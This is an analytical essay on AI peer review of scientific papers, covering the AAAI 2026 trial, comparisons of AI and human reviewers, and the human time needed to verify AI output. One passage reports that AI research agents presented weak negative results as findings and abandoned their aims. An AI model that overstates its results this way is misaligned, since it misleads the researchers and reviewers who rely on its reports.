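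### What tests of AI reviewers suggest about the human share

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI ran the largest trial of AI reviewing so far, adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticized and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper.

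At that price, the cost of AI review would hardly limit anyone. On the assumptions above, journals sent roughly 11 million submissions to reviewers in 2025. Reviewing a hundred times as many with AI would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a seventh of the estimated value of reviewers' time today.

The trial did not reduce human work, because AAAI did not replace any human reviewers. It probably added some, since everyone had an extra AI review to read and many complained about its length. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, and led by the most on identifying technical errors. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors. About half of the reviewers and chairs who assessed an AI review said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14 percent said the AI review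 had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. It caught 64 percent, compared with 43 percent for a single request to the same kind of model. It caught 76 percent of errors of correctness but only 45 percent of those concerning a paper's significance. These rates are not directly comparable with the quarter to a third of errors that human reviewers caught at medical journals, because the papers and errors were different. But the system's better results on correctness suggest that the human share of the work would fall faster for verification than for judging importance.

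Kim and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check an AI review. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They completed 109 assessments in 469 hours, so assessing all the reviews of a paper took one scientist about 4.3 hours on average. Each judgment took about seven minutes, counting a criticism twice if two scientists judged it.

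Each AI review in this study contained at most five criticisms, so checking a whole review would take about 36 minutes, or a tenth of a six-hour review. That would be enough if an editor only needed to know whether the AI's points were valid. If the expert had to spend the whole 4.3 hours, *s* would be about 0.7 and reviewers could handle only 1.4 times as many papers. The true time for checking one AI review is probably between these two, because the 4.3 hours also included judging the human reviews and filling in a survey.

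Some of that checking was necessary, because the scientists judged only 86 percent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, compared with 92 percent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were more often important, and 60 percent of them were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the top-rated human. The other two models did about as well as that human on this combined measure.

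People who check only what an AI reviewer wrote will not see what it missed. Three AI reviewers raised 59 percent of the human criticisms that the scientists rated best. One AI reviewer covered about a quarter of a human's report, as much as a second human did, so replacing one of three human reviewers would lose little. Replacing all three is riskier because AI reviewers repeat one another much more than people do. Two AI reviews shared about 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for two human reviews.

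Newer models seem to need less correction. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with human reviews of the same 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. GPT-5.5 compared the two sets, and former journal editors also judged a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

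Editors already act on human reports without checking every claim. If AI reports contain fewer false claims, an editor has no obvious reason to check them more closely, and the human share could fall well below a tenth. But King and Worthington studied advice to authors, and the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice led to better papers or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing.

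Reading the text more carefully may not catch some flaws. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories used 936 AI agents to produce 936 studies in 12 weeks. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but the referees barely distinguished the two groups. Telling them apart would have required examining the code and data as well, which human reviewers rarely do. The AI reviewers in Kim's study could open the submitted code, so machines may add checks that peer review now lacks, as well as saving time.

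Catalini and colleagues expect that people's capacity to verify results will become the main limit on economic growth, in science and elsewhere. In their model, the cost of doing a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether it was right. The value people can safely gain from AI then depends on how much of its output they can afford to check. Achim makes a similar argument about journals, also using a model.

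They also reject having AI check AI as a solution. They argue that the two may share blind spots, so the second AI creates false confidence. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found makes this concern reasonable, though it doesn't directly measure shared blind spots. A journal could learn more by planting errors in AI-written papers and comparing how often the model that wrote the paper, a different model and a human reviewer missed them.

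The tests so far are consistent with a human share of about 0.1 to 0.7 when an expert checks each AI review. The share could be much lower at journals that use AI reviews without this check, but the tests do not show how many serious errors those journals would let through.

### More papers without more knowledge

These calculations all treat the additional papers as worth reviewing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could produce such papers. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

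The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A second setup, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers also cannot represent all AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

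Their most encouraging finding for peer review is that AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults before the authors saw the papers. Across dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A conference could therefore have rejected such papers with little human effort, and a researcher who heeded the AI reviews would not have submitted them.

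Papers that are correct but unimportant are harder to screen out, because a program that looks for errors will pass them. In the experiment with 936 agents, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigor but lower on novelty and significance. Bichler and Gopal show that the value of sorting papers by significance, compared with screening them for validity, depends largely on the ratio of marginal papers to flawed ones. If a journal receives nine trivial papers for every false one, a perfect error detector removes only a tenth of the trivial and false papers combined.

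Papers of little value can erode the value of acceptance. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers that deserve serious consideration and accepts 300 of them, but also mistakenly accepts 2 percent of the low-value papers it receives.

| Low-value submissions | Accepted by mistake | Worthwhile share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 13% |

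The reviewers are equally accurate in every row. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a falling share of good papers makes acceptance less valuable, so some researchers with good papers stop submitting, which lowers the share again. Beyond a certain volume of poor submissions, the journal's credibility can collapse suddenly. To keep the share steady, the rate of mistaken acceptances would have to fall roughly in proportion to the increase in poor submissions, so reviewers would need to be more accurate when they have the least time.

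Bichler and Gopal also find that journals may encourage the wrong kind of work if reviewers reward good presentation. A modest reward did little harm when writing well took effort that was hard to fake. As good presentation becomes easier to produce, the same reward can draw authors away from improving the research. Bichler and Gopal recommend review forms that assess a paper's contribution first and separately from its polish. This would not take much extra time, but reviewers may find it hard to ignore how clearly a paper reads. In their model, AI does the technical screening and people decide which papers matter. They assume only that people can be held accountable to a research community for these decisions, not that people make them better than AI.

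### Reviewing only the papers that people use

Hahnel's answer is to publish papers first and select the important ones later. Suppose a journal's staff spend nine minutes sorting each submission, about 1 percent of the 15 hours that its reviews would now take. They send a tenth of the papers to full review, and AI halves the human time each of those needs. The human time per submission is then

*0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06 of today's time*

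The same workforce could handle nearly 17 times as many papers, compared with twice as many if AI halved reviewing time but every paper still got a full review. At a hundred times today's output, nine minutes of sorting per paper would use up all the time people now spend on reviewing, so machines would have to do most of the first sorting too.

Whether a paper is worth reviewing depends partly on how many people will rely on it. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious error, three reviewers together catch it 66 percent of the time, and everyone who builds on the flawed result wastes 20 hours. Review then saves an average of 1.3 hours per user. Three reviews take 18 hours, so they save more time than they take only if about 14 or more people build on the paper. Under these assumptions, many papers would not justify a full review. The threshold would be much lower for a clinical trial, where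 one reader might use a false result to treat hundreds of patients.

An editor cannot know which papers people will use. A journal could wait to review a paper until researchers started to build on it, but the first to do so would risk relying on undetected errors. Waiting also would not help a hiring committee judge a researcher whose papers nobody has used yet.

Others argue that researchers will discover which results are true by trying to use them. This works well for software or a method that anyone can run, but for experimental results it shifts the work of checking from reviewers to laboratories. Google DeepMind gives the example of Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and an AI system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices showed any benefit, while two of the AI's blocked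 the scarring. No reviewer could have reliably identified the effective drugs by reading the proposals. But such tests take laboratory time, and the scientists in Codreanu's survey already have growing backlogs of their own ideas.

### Where machines can check results

Mathematics comes closest to removing the limit on how far review can scale. A proof assistant checks the proof itself, so people only have to check the formal statement. For a long proof, this could reduce the human share of the verification work to well below 1%.

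Mathematicians would still need time to understand the results. Thang Luong, who leads one of Google DeepMind's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. This shortage differs from the one reviewers face today. A mathematician can safely build on a correct theorem without reading its proof, but somebody still has to notice that the theorem is useful.

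Few other fields have anything as decisive as a proof assistant. A program can rerun an analysis and compare the numbers, but it cannot confirm from a file that a laboratory treated the mice as described. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) proposes separate certificates for different kinds of checking. Machines would handle most checks of specific claims, such as whether the numbers agree, the references exist and the code runs. People would certify the results as a whole and the way the paper frames its question. Readers could then see how much checking a paper had received, rather than seeing a single label that may mean anything from a quick read to a full reproduction.

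Lovén thinks the limit may ultimately be how much machine judgment a research community will accept before it stops trusting the journals that use it. Better software alone cannot raise that limit, but checks that anyone can repeat could raise it over time. At AAAI, 61.5 percent of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, but respondents had seen these reviews only alongside human ones, and many of those who commented objected on principle to any use of AI.

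Lovén knows of nobody who systematically measures how much machine judgment readers will accept. Journals could start measuring it by letting authors choose human or AI review and labelling each published paper with the type of review it received. If readers cited human-reviewed papers more than AI-reviewed papers of similar quality, or universities counted only human-reviewed papers toward promotion, humans would still do a large share of reviews even where machines reviewed just as well.
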